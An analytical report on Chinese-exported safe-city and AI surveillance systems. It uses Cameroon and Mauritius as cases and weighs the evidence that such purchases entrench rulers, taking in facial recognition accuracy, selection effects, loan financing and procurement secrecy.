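# Exported AI surveillance and the entrenchment of unaccountable state power

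## The technology, the question and the terms

AI surveillance means monitoring people with software that recognises faces, number plates or behaviour, which lets a small police staff watch a whole city. Governments often buy it abroad, most prominently from Chinese firms, as a safe-city system, which combines cameras, recognition software, communications and a police command centre. Sellers also market this package as a "smart city". Buyers usually cite crime, traffic and terrorism. Critics argue that the trade also helps rulers in the importing country (the one whose government or firms buy the technology from abroad) suppress opponents and stay in office. It is hard to establish how often that happens, and one purchase in Central Africa illustrates most of the difficulties.

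In February 2017 the government of Cameroon announced a contract with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer, on the front page of its newspaper, the *Cameroon Tribune*. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, by the political scientists Carter and Carter (2025), quotes the terms: 1,500 cameras in regional capitals and other strategic points, nine command centres, and 2,000 "portable listening devices equipped with cameras". The last item probably refers to two-way radios, since *Bank of China provides $41.6 million loan for Phase 2*, an entry in AidData's database of Chinese state-backed finance, lists 2,000 portable two-way radios instead.

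The Huawei announcement came in the middle of an internet shutdown in Cameroon's two Anglophone regions. Lawyers, teachers and students from the English-speaking minority, about a fifth of the population, had been protesting since October 2016. In January 2017 the government arrested the movement's leaders and cut off the regions' internet for 92 days, according to International Crisis Group's *Cameroon's Anglophone Crisis at the Crossroads* (2017).

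Eight years later President Paul Biya, in power since 1982, won a disputed eighth term. Human Rights Watch's *Cameroon* (2025) documents that security forces used live ammunition against the protests and that lawyers for the detainees counted up to 2,000 arrests. *Cameroon's President Biya returns after a long stay abroad raises health concerns* (Akua, 2026) reported that Biya, at 93, was still president in August 2026 and that a separatist insurgency continued in the west.

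Cameroon's government bought cameras while under pressure, and Biya stayed in power, but this does not show that the cameras helped him. He had abolished presidential term limits in 2008, years before Huawei installed anything. Human Rights Watch's account of the 2025 crackdown focuses on gunfire and mass detention and does not describe the police using cameras. To establish that the purchase had a political effect, we would need to know what would have happened in Cameroon without it.

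### Four products

People use "surveillance technology" for at least four products, which work differently and often come from different sellers.

- **Camera networks with recognition software.** This is the core of a safe-city system. Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with a stored set of faces and returns likely matches; the police can load it with a watchlist, the set of people it should look for. This product depends on AI.
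- **Internet-monitoring equipment.** Devices inside the network carry out deep packet inspection: they examine passing traffic, which allows an operator to monitor, filter or block it. Carter and Carter cite research that found Huawei devices of this type in 72 countries, and censorship with them in at least 18. Fixed rules are enough for much of this work, so it does not require AI.
- **Phone spyware.** An agency infects one person's phone and can then read messages and follow the phone's location. Spyware relies on flaws in software or on tricking the user, and again needs no AI.
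- **Population databases.** These tie an identity number to other records. The Chinese firm ZTE supplied servers for Venezuela's "fatherland card", which stores party membership, personal finances and medical histories. A database is ordinary computing, but it matters to the cameras, because recognition software can only name people whose photographs the state already holds.

The products do mix in practice. In Uganda, Huawei engineers helped the police operate spyware on an opposition leader's phone. Such stories are evidence of a supplier's willingness to help, not of what AI cameras do, though people often cite them as evidence about safe cities.

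The same caution applies to the statistics. Carter and Carter count Huawei projects of all sorts, including telephone networks and training, and measure what happens to internet filtering, internet shutdowns, social media monitoring and arrests for online content. These outcomes are all forms of digital repression, meaning the use of digital tools to monitor, censor, disconnect or punish opponents and critics, but none of them is a measure of facial recognition in the street.

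### From Golden Shield to the policy alarm

China first built these tools for its own use. In 1998 the Chinese Communist Party launched the Golden Shield Project, and by 2005 its first phase had joined population databases, identity tracking and internet surveillance into one system. Cameras became prominent later, and in 2017 the party announced that it had completed Sky Net, a network of 176 million cameras, with plans for 626 million by 2020.

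Huawei began marketing safe-city systems to foreign governments in 2010, before Sky Net. By 2019 it had installed them in 700 cities, according to the figures Carter and Carter use.

This growth caused alarm in Washington and elsewhere. The democracy watchdog Freedom House warned in 2018 that Chinese firms were equipping repressive governments. In 2020 the *Washington Post*'s editorial board accused the Chinese Communist Party of exporting "digital authoritarianism" to remake the world in its image, and a Senate committee took a similar view that year.

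*When it Comes to Digital Authoritarianism, China is a Challenge* (Feldstein, 2020) was more sceptical. Feldstein had surveyed 176 countries and found AI surveillance in at least 75, in the form of safe-city platforms, facial recognition or "smart policing". Chinese firms led the market, but American, French, British, German, Spanish and Israeli firms also sold these systems. China was a minor exporter of hacking tools. Of the 528 companies in a 2016 count by the campaign group Privacy International, over 87 percent were based in countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Feldstein saw few signs of a grand Chinese strategy. He also stressed, as more alarmed accounts tended not to, that owning a system shows only what a government could do with it.

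Neither camp had much evidence. Carter and Carter looked back at the debate and found "virtually no quantitative evidence" behind policymakers' consensus.

### Regimes, accountability and entrenchment

Most of the quantitative work that followed sorts countries by regime type, and how it sorts them affects the results. Polity, one of the two most widely used scales, runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). It scores countries on how they choose their chief executive, how far other institutions constrain that person, and how open political competition is. Researchers commonly classify countries that score +6 or higher as democracies.

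The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project asks country experts several hundred questions and combines the answers into indices. Its electoral democracy index, also called polyarchy, runs from 0 to 1 and covers clean elections, the right to vote, elected office-holders, and freedom of association and expression.

V-Dem's index is continuous, so each study has to choose its own cut-off for democracy. Carter and Carter call a country a democracy above 0.42, and report that their results hold when they lower the cut-off to 0.33, raise it to 0.5 or 0.6, or instead split countries at zero on the Polity scale. A country at 0.45 would be a democracy under their main rule but an autocracy under either of the higher cut-offs. The choice of cut-off also affects which countries count as "weak democracies", meaning those that hold elections but score below a study's threshold for full democracy. Feldstein,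 writing in the National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2022), uses V-Dem scores to identify weak democracies and hybrid regimes as "swing states", where politics is still partly open but the guardrails are weak or missing, and considers the risks from AI surveillance particularly acute there.

Accountability is the ability of others to question and sanction a ruler. Political scientists divide it by who does the questioning:

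- **Vertical accountability** belongs to voters. In Cameroon it would mean an election that Biya could lose.
- **Horizontal accountability** belongs to courts and legislatures. When the police opened a second command centre in 2023, Cameroon had no specific law on personal data, and the digital rights campaigner Colbert Gwain complained that parliament had no oversight of the project.
- **Diagonal accountability** belongs to the media and civil society, who expose abuses so that voters, judges and legislators can act on them.

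Entrenchment is a lasting fall in the chance that anyone can remove or constrain a ruler or regime. Long tenure alone does not establish it. In a made-up example, a ruler faces a 5 percent chance of removal each year, and surveillance permanently cuts this to 4 percent. The expected wait until removal rises from 20 years to 25, which is a large effect, but the chance of staying in power for the next eight years rises only from about 66 percent to 72 percent. Finding one country's ruler still in power after eight years is therefore almost no evidence of whether surveillance lowered the chance of removal.

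A regime can also outlast its ruler. In April 2026 Cameroon's parliament restored the post of vice president, and Biya can appoint and dismiss the vice president at will. If this arrangement passes power to his chosen successor, the regime will continue without him.

### From purchase to longer rule

An imported system can entrench a ruler only if a series of things goes right for the buyer, and each has to be shown with its own kind of evidence.

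| Link | What has to happen | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | A government signs a contract and finds the money | Contracts, loan records, budgets |
| Installation | The supplier puts up cameras and connects them | Site visits, audits, independent counts |
| Working use | Operators find real people with the system | Match logs, error rates, footage in court |
| Political use | The police turn it on opponents | Watchlists, leaked orders, officers' testimony, arrests that investigators can trace to a match |
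| Change in opponents' behaviour | People stay at home, or organisers lose the chance to mobilise | Surveys and protest counts, set against similar places without the system |
| Weaker checks | Voters, courts or the press lose their hold on the ruler | Accountability scores and court records, set against similar countries |
| Longer rule | The chance of removal falls and stays low | Removal rates over many countries and years |

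Surveillance can reduce protest through deterrence or preemption. Deterrence means that people stay away from protests because they expect the state to identify and punish them. Preemption means that the state identifies and stops organisers before a protest grows. Protest can also fall because people are content, so the cause of a decline is ambiguous without a comparison.

The evidence on Cameroon is good at the top of the table but quickly becomes sparse further down. The purchase is well documented. AidData records a contract between the national police and Huawei from February 2017, and Bank of China loans of about $42 million each in 2018 and 2019. The plan covered all ten regional capitals, including Bamenda and Buea in the Anglophone regions. It expanded an older programme; AidData's *China donates security cameras to Cameroon* dates the first Huawei cameras to 2014, when the stated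 concern was the jihadist group Boko Haram.

Published counts of the cameras installed in Cameroon conflict. Techpoint Africa's *Security or privacy invasion* put the number at 2,000 in August 2019, when the government opened a command centre in the capital, Yaoundé. Biometric Update's *Cameroon launches video surveillance with live facial recognition in largest city* gave 3,000 in June 2023, and ITWeb Africa gave about 1,500 in March 2024. Networks do not usually shrink by half in a year, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. The second phase still had no lender in December 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Cameroon live facial recognition project still trying to identify a banker*.

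The evidence that the system works in practice is mostly a promise from the police, who wrote in a document explaining the project that "crowds will no longer be anonymous". The Douala centre opened in 2023 with live facial recognition. Earlier that year, kidnappers seized the journalist Martinez Zogo in Yaoundé, a city full of cameras, and murdered him. Gwain pointed out months later that the authorities had shown no footage. The cameras may have failed, or someone may have preferred not to show what they recorded. An outsider cannot tell which, and the two possibilities have very different implications for how dangerous the system is.

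There is even less evidence of political use. In October 2025, gendarmes detained a man who had sent a voice message to a family WhatsApp group urging relatives to vote for the opposition. That suggests an informer or access to a phone, since a street camera would not have picked up the message. People in Douala protested more than two years after live facial recognition arrived there, so it did not deter everyone, though more might have come without it.

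The links need not operate in order. If a government advertises its cameras on a front page, the announcement may frighten and deter people before the supplier has installed any. Evidence for one link also does not establish the next. Carter and Carter's estimates cover the links from purchase to political use, but not whether the extra repression then keeps rulers in office.

### The selection effect

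Direct evidence alone can settle some of these links. A leaked watchlist that includes opposition politicians proves political use, with no need for comparison with other countries. The later links are claims about what would have happened without the technology, so simply comparing buyers with non-buyers can badly mislead.

The selection effect is a misleading association that arises because governments already turning repressive are more likely to buy surveillance technology. Suppose ten of twenty governments face serious unrest and become more repressive, while the other ten are calm and do not change. Eight of the troubled governments and two of the calm ones buy cameras. Eight of the ten buyers then become more repressive, compared with two of the ten non-buyers, a gap of 60 percentage points. The cameras have no effect in this example. Unrest caused the repression and made purchases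 more likely.

In the example, the solution is to compare troubled governments only with each other. All ten became more repressive, both the eight that bought and the two that did not, so the apparent effect of buying disappears. Real studies are harder because researchers have no list of which governments are "troubled". Carter and Carter use generalized synthetic control, a statistical method that uses patterns in non-buyers to estimate what would have happened to a buyer without the purchase.

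A study that dates surveillance from the signing of a contract could also attribute to the cameras a crackdown that happened before they were switched on. Huawei's projects typically take several years to carry out, and Cameroon's Douala centre opened six years after the contract.

Methods based on past trends cannot fully account for a ruler who decides to crack down and orders cameras as part of the same decision. The earlier trend doesn't predict the crackdown, and the purchase and the repression arrive together. Cameroon's government arrested the Anglophone leaders in January 2017 and signed with Huawei in February.

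## How a safe-city system turns images into names

Cameroon's cameras could have helped the government against its opponents only if the police could get names from them, or if people believed the police could. Turning a street image into a name takes several steps, and any of them can fail. Some of the best public evidence on how well these steps work comes from Britain, where police forces publish results and an independent laboratory has tested the software on street video. A force with worse cameras, older photographs or fewer trained officers would probably do worse.

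### From camera to police action

Live facial recognition compares the faces in a video feed with a watchlist while people walk past. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested one such system, NeoFace from the Japanese firm NEC, alongside police operations in London and Cardiff. A live search runs roughly as follows:

1. **Camera.** A camera films everyone who crosses a chosen stretch of pavement.
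2. **Face detection.** Software finds the faces in each frame and drops those that are too small or turned too far away. The London settings required at least 60 pixels between the eyes.
3. **Template.** The software converts each face into a set of numbers, called a template. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar numbers.
4. **Comparison.** The software compares the new template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.
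5. **Threshold.** The police choose a minimum score, and the software ignores weaker matches. The score is not a probability, and each developer uses its own scale, so 0.6 does not mean "60 percent sure".
6. **Alert.** An officer receives the street image beside the watchlist photograph.
7. **Human check.** The officer decides whether the two pictures show the same person.
8. **Police action.** Officers stop the person, ask questions, and then make an arrest or let them go.

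Setting the threshold involves a trade-off between missed matches and false alerts. The hit rate is the share of watchlisted people passing the camera whom the system recognises. The false-alert rate is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly matches to somebody on the list. To measure both, Mansfield's team sent hired extras and police cadets past the cameras about 4,000 times in the summer of 2022. It then replayed the video against some 178,000 police photographs, with and without the walkers' pictures on the list.

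| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alert rate, 178,000 photographs | Estimated false-alert rate, 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | None seen | Under 0.004% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |

A longer watchlist produces more false alerts because the software compares each passer-by with more faces. A government that lists 100,000 people should expect about ten times as many false alerts as one that lists 10,000, unless it raises the threshold for a match and misses more of the people it wants. Some newer algorithms keep the false-alert rate steady as the list grows.

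### Stored video, number plates and phones

The police can also search after the event. They can compare a still from recorded video with a database of named photographs, or use a known person's photograph to look for that face in old recordings. Neither search requires them to have put the person on a watchlist beforehand, so a government can decide after a protest whom it wants to identify.

British police run about 25,000 searches of the first kind each month, against roughly 19 million photographs of people in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained operator looks through the possible matches, and an investigating officer reviews any the operator confirms. When the right person was in the database, the software returned them in over 99 percent of test searches.

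If the person is not in the database, a search without a similarity threshold still returns its usual number of faces, all belonging to other people. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that only a human investigation can then clear those people.

Number-plate recognition is an easier problem. Software reads the characters on a plate and checks them against a list. The vehicle register supplies the name of the owner, who may not have been driving.

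Phone records can make up for weak facial recognition. Mobile networks log which phones are near which masts, and where people must register their SIM cards, the police can match a phone number to a name. Suppose cameras film an unidentified organiser at three meetings in different parts of a city with a million phones, and 10,000 phones are near each meeting. If people moved around independently, about 100 other phones would be near both of the first two meetings by chance, and about one would be near all three. The police would have only a couple of names to check, without having recognised anyone's face. In reality, the organiser's friends would probably attend the same meetings, which would make the list longer but hardly less useful to a government looking for a network.

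### Accuracy in tests and on the street

NIST also runs the best-known benchmark for facial recognition. In the February 2026 results, NEC had an error rate of 0.06 percent when searching still photographs of 12 million people (NEC, 2026). By August, IDEMIA Public Security had taken first place on the same search (IDEMIA Public Security, 2026).

These figures are a poor guide to false alerts on a street. NIST ranks algorithms by how many people they miss while holding false positives at 3 in 1,000 searches, as Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score* explained in 2024. The 0.06 percent is therefore almost certainly a miss rate. A false-alert rate of 3 in 1,000 would be far too high for live surveillance, because a crowd of 100,000 would set off about 300 false alerts. People also hold still for a police photograph but rarely for a street camera.

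In Mansfield's street tests, NeoFace recognized 89 percent of the walkers at its default threshold after the team adjusted the face-detection settings. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) ran the same 2022 video through software from the Israeli firm Corsight. That software also recognized 89 percent and, with a watchlist of 18,000 photographs, produced one false alert per 5,700 people.

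But when University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past Essex Police's camera vans, Corsight's software found only 50.7 percent of those on the watchlist at the same threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. False matches were very rare in this test too. Differences in conditions, such as the cameras, the light and the way people walked past, most likely explain the gap. A buyer therefore can't assume that a rate of 89 percent measured in one place will hold elsewhere.

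Mansfield measured the effects of some of these conditions. The hit rate fell from 91 percent to 85 percent when more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera. On the busiest day it was 91 percent for taller people but 77 percent for people shorter than 170 cm, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them. Extreme heat in Cardiff made the cameras fail, and the replacement found noticeably fewer people until the team changed the settings. A protest in a hot city would combine several of these problems.

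A low hit rate matters less where a person passes many cameras. If each pass had an independent 50 percent chance of recognition, five passes would give a 97 percent chance of at least one match. The passes are not independent, since a bad watchlist photograph lowers the chance of recognition on every pass, but a citywide network still has more chances than a van to recognize someone, and more chances to flag the wrong person.

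Error rates also differ across groups. With one algorithm in NIST's tests, false positives were about 200 times as common for women born in East Asia as for women born in Eastern Europe. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of the Eastern European women. The make-up of the database explains part of the gaps, because it held far more East Asian women whom an algorithm could match by mistake. Gaps in false positives remain even with good photographs, and poor photographs mainly increase misses, for example when a camera underexposes darker skin.

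This is a particular concern for exports because buyers often use the threshold that the supplier recommends, which the supplier may have chosen by testing on a different population. A setting that produces few false alerts in one country could produce many in another. NIST advises testing the installed system and setting the threshold for whichever group has the most false positives. In Mansfield's data, Black participants had a disproportionate number of false matches at the lowest thresholds, but nobody had any at a threshold of 0.64.

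### The same software in two crowds

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. Suppose 100,000 people pass cameras with a 90 percent hit rate and a 0.1 percent false-alert rate. British police guidance treats that false-alert rate as about the highest acceptable in most operations.

If 500 people in the crowd are on the watchlist, the system finds 450 and wrongly flags about 100 of the rest, so 82 percent of alerts are right. If only 50 are, it finds 45 and still wrongly flags about 100, so only 31 percent of alerts are right. In general, with *w* people on the watchlist in a crowd of *n*, a hit rate *h* and a false-alert rate *f*, the share of correct alerts is *hw* / (*hw* + *f*(*n* − *w*)).

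Better software helps a great deal. Mansfield estimates one false alert per 6,000 people for a watchlist of 10,000 photographs. At that rate, the crowd with 50 wanted people would set off about 17 false alerts, and 73 percent of all alerts would be right.

False alerts were about equally rare in two London facial recognition operations in 2026, but nearly all the alerts were correct in one and none were in the other. The figures in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) add up to about 293,000 faces and 221 alerts at four sites around Notting Hill over the Carnival weekend. Officers confirmed 219 alerts as correct and one as false. British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got no correct alerts and one false one, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the privacy campaign group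 Big Brother Watch. Neither set of figures measures how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

### Whom do errors restrain?

False alerts have consequences for a police force that has to answer to courts, regulators and the press. South East Londoner reported that after one such alert, officers in London held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. He brought a legal challenge. The Metropolitan Police also had to explain in its yearly report why eight of its ten false alerts involved Black people. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) quoted the force's explanation that the sample was very small.

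Essex Police paused its cameras over a different kind of disparity. The Cambridge researchers had found that the system was significantly more likely to correctly recognise Black participants than others, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. A Black person on the watchlist is therefore more likely to be caught than a white person on it.

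A government that wants to intimidate people can tolerate mistakes. In the crowd with 50 wanted people, its police could detain all 145 people the system flagged. They would catch 45 of the 50, and the 100 wrongful detentions might frighten others away from the next protest.

Even so, errors make the system somewhat less useful to such a government. Deterrence works only if staying away from a protest is safer than attending, so it weakens if the cameras flag commuters as readily as protesters. Errors weaken preemption more, because an organiser whom the cameras miss can keep organising. Wrongful stops also take up the time of officers who could be looking for the right people.

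Accountability does not work automatically. The search software for Britain's police database had a false positive rate of 0.04 percent for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people, according to DIGIT's account of the laboratory's tests. The Home Office says the bias arises only in limited circumstances, and it has bought replacement software.

Officials had known of the bias for over a year. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed that police forces had successfully lobbied to keep using the biased version because a more accurate one gave them fewer potential suspects. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the problem only in late 2025. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing"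 nobody had told the regulator earlier. Errors restrain the police only when someone outside the force learns of them and has the power to act.

### Where installed systems break

Many installed cameras do not work. Lahore's safe-city system, which Huawei supplied, combines facial recognition with number-plate tracking. In September 2022, ProPakistani (2022) reported that 2,500 of the system's 7,678 cameras were not working and that almost 1,000 facial-recognition cameras were malfunctioning. In Islamabad, where a Huawei system cost about $100 million, a legislative committee found half the cameras out of order, according to BloombergQuint's *Huawei’s Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype*.

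Poor maintenance seems to be one reason cameras fail. A county committee in Nairobi found that 26 of 42 cameras in a city-centre project were not working, and the Auditor General's 2015/16 report called the project a "total failure", according to Nairobi News' *Sh437m CCTV project in Nairobi’s CBD a massive flop*. In The Standard's *Why Sh437 million CCTV cameras in Nairobi are not working*, a county official said the county had not budgeted for maintenance because it had never been given control of the system. In Uganda, the acting head of police technology blamed dust and rain, which degrade both cameras and footage without timely upkeep, according to the Daily Monitor's *Mega CCTV project called into question*.

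More recent figures are better but still poor. The Democratic Alliance, an opposition party in South Africa's Gauteng province with an obvious interest in the matter, reported that about 28 percent of cameras there were not working (Waters 2026, *Another Lesufi failure*). In Delhi, over 32,000 of 264,000 cameras were not working and contractors had never installed another 15,000, according to NDTV's *32,000 Faulty Cameras, 15,000 Missing*.

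These systems can still do harm when many of their cameras are broken, because a government can have the cameras repaired if it is willing to pay. In June 2023 Huawei agreed to repair Lahore's cameras, with a target of 6,500 working by mid-August, according to The Express Tribune's *Chinese firm to repair PSCA cameras* (2023). Broken cameras may also deter people, as may cameras that have been announced but not yet installed. But a study that counts contracts or installed cameras will overstate how much surveillance a government can carry out.

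Even when the cameras work, a safe-city system needs photographs and staff to identify people. The software cannot name people who are not in the identity register, and it will fail to recognize more of those who are if their photographs are many years old.

Staffing is harder to fix with equipment. Statewatch's *England* describes a pilot in Croydon, the nearest British equivalent to a safe-city network, in which the Metropolitan Police monitored cameras remotely but still sent officers into the street to make the stops. If all 1,500 cameras in Cameroon's 2017 contract ran live recognition and each saw 10,000 faces a day, a rate of one false alert per 6,000 faces would produce 2,500 false alerts a day, in addition to the correct ones. The police would have to raise the threshold, shorten the watchlist, switch off recognition on most cameras, or ignore many alerts.

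### What newer AI adds

The same 1,500 cameras would record 36,000 hours of video a day, far more than any police force could watch. Newer AI models let an officer search recordings by typing a description, such as "man in a red shirt carrying a banner". Developers train these models on pictures paired with captions, so that an image and a phrase describing it produce similar sets of numbers. The software then ranks video clips by how closely their numbers match those of the phrase, much as facial recognition ranks faces.

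Such a search can find somebody whose face is hidden or whose photograph the state does not have. It can also find people by what they are doing, such as handing out leaflets. But it returns a clip, so the police still need a face match, a number plate or a phone record to get a name. Because it ranks clips by how well they fit the description, it may return the closest one even when nobody in the recordings matches.

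The Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua began marketing text search of this kind in 2025. It works on ordinary recordings, so a city could in principle add it to cameras it already owns. The marketing does not show whether police in importing countries use it, and we cannot estimate its hit rate from a sales demonstration with well-chosen clips.

Language models can also turn a person's arrests, plate sightings and call logs into a short account of where the person goes and whom they meet. This would otherwise take analysts hours, so it could reduce the number of people a government needs for surveillance. But a model can merge the records of two people with the same name, or add a meeting that isn't in the logs. An officer can check a face alert in seconds by comparing two pictures, but somebody has to read the records to check a summary.

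## How the systems are sold, financed and recorded

Chinese sellers of surveillance systems often bring financing along with the technology. One of the best-documented sales was to Mauritius, an Indian Ocean island state with a long democratic record. Kasenally reconstructs the sale in *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project* from a budget speech, parliamentary questions, an audit report and interviews, some with anonymous insiders.

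### From pitch to loan

The Mauritian police had been discussing an upgrade to their cameras. In 2015, according to one insider, Huawei submitted a bid before the government had invited any. The upgrade grew into a full safe-city system with 4,000 cameras, a radio network and a command centre. The public first heard of it in the 2016/17 budget, which described a pilot. The estimated cost is $455 million over twenty years. There was no public discussion of what the police needed, so nobody outside government could ask whether the cheaper upgrade would have been enough.

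Sellers adapt their pitch to the buyer. Greitens (2020) points out in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* that Huawei's marketing stresses extremism in the Middle East, crime in Latin America and data management in Europe. The officials who approve the purchases are often mayors, provincial governors or heads of public safety. Voters or superiors judge them on crime, jobs and tourism, sometimes with an election approaching. These officials can have reason to buy an off-the-shelf Chinese system even if they have no interest in repression, because it can be running sooner than one the city assembles from several suppliers.

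The money usually comes as a loan tied to the supplier. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) describes a typical package, in which the Export-Import Bank of China, a state bank that finances trade, lends $250 million at a low rate and the borrower buys cameras from Hikvision and a command centre from Huawei or ZTE. In 2018 the bank agreed to lend 94 percent of the cost of a 12,000-camera system in the Philippines. According to Military Africa, the bank financed 85 percent of Nigeria's police network and the government paid the other 15 percent.

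A tied loan can be a good deal for the borrower, but it can also make competition between suppliers nearly meaningless. Suppose a Chinese firm offers a system for $100 million with a twenty-year loan at 2 percent interest. A rival offers the same system for $80 million, but the government would have to borrow commercially at 8 percent over the same period. The Chinese offer costs about $6.1 million a year and the rival's about $8.1 million, so the rival loses despite its lower price. A finance minister who picks the Chinese offer makes a sensible financial choice, regardless of how the police intend to use the cameras.

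The loan also pushes most of the cost onto later governments. Mauritius's loan runs for twenty years from April 2018, and the state guarantees it, so taxpayers are liable if the borrower fails to pay. A legislature has its best chance to intervene before anyone signs, because it can refuse to back the loan until it has seen the contract.

### The contract and the people who could not read it

In late 2017 the Mauritian cabinet decided that the police should contract with Mauritius Telecom, which then borrowed from the Chinese bank in place of the government and leased the system to the police. Because Mauritius Telecom is a private company, it is not subject to parliamentary scrutiny.

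The Mauritian government also held no competitive tender. Procurement law exempts purchases that protect national security or defence "where the Prime Minister so determines", and the government used the exemption. A tender produces a published specification and losing bidders who have the motive and the documents to go to court, so without one a purchase may never come before a judge.

Members of parliament asked about the loan, the cost and the privacy of the data in 2018 and 2019, but the government treated the contracts as confidential. When the National Audit Office then sought the lease agreements, the police refused to hand them over, citing a clause in the agreements. The auditors also found 760 million rupees of spending, about $25 million, with no payment vouchers or supporting documents. The missing records are a serious bookkeeping failure, but they do not prove theft. An insider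 told Kasenally that the secrecy and corruption were linked, but Kasenally could not establish whether this was true of the project.

This secrecy came at least partly from Mauritius itself. The tender exemption was Mauritian law, and the leases that the auditors could not see seem to have been agreements between the Mauritian police and a Mauritian company. A government buying from an American or Israeli supplier could have used the same tools to hide the purchase. Chinese lending may also have contributed. Malik, Parks and colleagues, in *Banking on the Belt and Road*, describe it as "shrouded in secrecy", and Kasenally notes that confidentiality clauses recur in large projects that China funds.

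Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a government paid a fair price. The Mauritian system works out at roughly $114,000 per camera, compared with about $33,000 in the Philippine plan. The Mauritian price may include two decades of software licences and maintenance that the Philippine price leaves out, or Mauritius may have overpaid. An auditor with the contract could probably find out quickly.

The government had maintained that the police held the footage, but a trial produced a different account, more or less by accident. Police officers testified that Mauritius Telecom held it, and the company quickly replied that a government data centre did. The conflicting accounts matter because an opposition politician who fears misuse of the footage needs to know whom to sue. The country's data protection law is among the better ones in Africa, but the prime minister can set it aside for national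 or public security, and the code of practice for the cameras applies that exemption to their data.

Legislators in the Philippines had more information but got it late. The government signed its agreement during a state visit by China's president, Xi Jinping. Over the following months, lawmakers raised concerns about privacy and Huawei's legal duties to the Chinese state, and the interior secretary replied that Filipinos would manage the system and all its data. The lawmakers were objecting to a signed international agreement with a loan attached, which is much harder to stop than a proposal.

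### Installation, maintenance and police training

Auditors and committees have had the most success after installation, when outsiders can see whether the cameras work. Kenya's auditor general and a Pakistani legislative committee both exposed broken systems at this stage, but the money had already been spent.

The buyer may also find it hard to switch suppliers. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that high replacement costs can lock countries in to Huawei's equipment. A new government that dislikes the system inherits the debt and, quite possibly, a police force that depends on the system.

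Police also need training to run the system. Kasenally could not find out who provided it in Mauritius, although a deputy police commissioner appeared in a Huawei promotional video. Researchers have much better data on the training that the Chinese state offers foreign police, which is distinct from training by suppliers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) identified nearly 900 police, security and paramilitary trainings for at least 138 countries between 2000 and 2025. That averages six or seven per country over 25 years, so although the programme reaches many countries, most have probably not received much training.

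China has also built police training facilities in Nepal, Costa Rica, Samoa and Uzbekistan over the past 12 years, according to an October 2026 notice published alongside the Strauss Center's *China’s Authoritarian Exports* (2025).

Formal agreements partly show what the training is for. *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements* (Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz, 2026) collects 205 agreements that China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the country's police, signed between 2006 and 2025. They involve at least 74 countries. Of the 170 bilateral agreements, 69 mention transnational crime, 61 mention drugs and 52 mention building up police forces. The last category can include training, trade in equipment and technical support, though in Europe it often means joint patrols with local officers.

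These agreements are a poor guide to which countries are importing repression. The United States is among the ministry's five most frequent partners, mostly because of agreements on drugs, migration and cybercrime. The texts are also hard to get, so Zhuang and colleagues mostly had to work from titles, official descriptions and news reports. More than a quarter of the agreements are "meeting minutes", none of which the public can read in full, and 27 of the bilateral agreements specify no topic.

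The dataset's apparent completeness depends on which Chinese figure it is compared with. The ministry's annual totals for 2008 to 2018 add up to 126 agreements, and Zhuang and colleagues found 122 for the same years. But in 2023 Chinese sources reported more than 400 agreements with 110 countries. The larger number probably includes older agreements and some that other parts of the government signed.

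Countries with more agreements also tend to receive more training and more visits from senior Chinese security officials. A count of courses is not enough to infer that these activities and the supply of cameras form a single programme of exported control. We would need course materials or personal accounts showing that Chinese instructors taught trainees to use a safe-city system, and against whom.

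### The main records of sales

Several groups have tried to count the sales, and their totals differ because they counted different things. Freedom House covered 18 countries with Chinese surveillance technology in 2018, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, covered 43 in April 2019, as Greitens notes. Feldstein's index for the Carnegie Endowment appeared that September. CSIS later published a list of Huawei agreements, and Greitens published a dataset of Chinese policing platforms.

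AidData's *Global Chinese Development Finance Dataset, Version 2.0* covers 13,427 projects with Chinese state money. Two smaller records that draw on AidData's work are easy to confuse. One covers 153 Huawei projects, and the other covers 155 AI projects by any Chinese supplier. *AidData and RAND release new dataset, report on China’s AI exports* (Solomon, 2023) describes the second, which comes from a collaboration with the research organisation RAND.

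| Record | Unit counted | Years | Coverage | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldstein's Carnegie index | Country | To 2019 | At least 75 of 176 countries, sellers from anywhere | AI surveillance: safe-city platforms, facial recognition or smart policing |
| CSIS | Agreement | Sources to September 2019 | 73 agreements in 52 countries, Huawei only | Contracts, memorandums and other collaboration on at least one public-security product |
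| Greitens | Country | 2008–2019 | At least 80 countries, Chinese platforms only | A police platform that combines data and supports a command centre |
| AidData, Huawei projects | Project | 2000–2017 | 153 projects in 64 countries, about $1.6 billion | Huawei projects of all sorts, including telephone networks |
| AidData and RAND (Solomon) | Project | 2000–2017 | 155 projects in 51 countries, nearly $4.5 billion | Chinese state-financed projects that use AI or build infrastructure for it |
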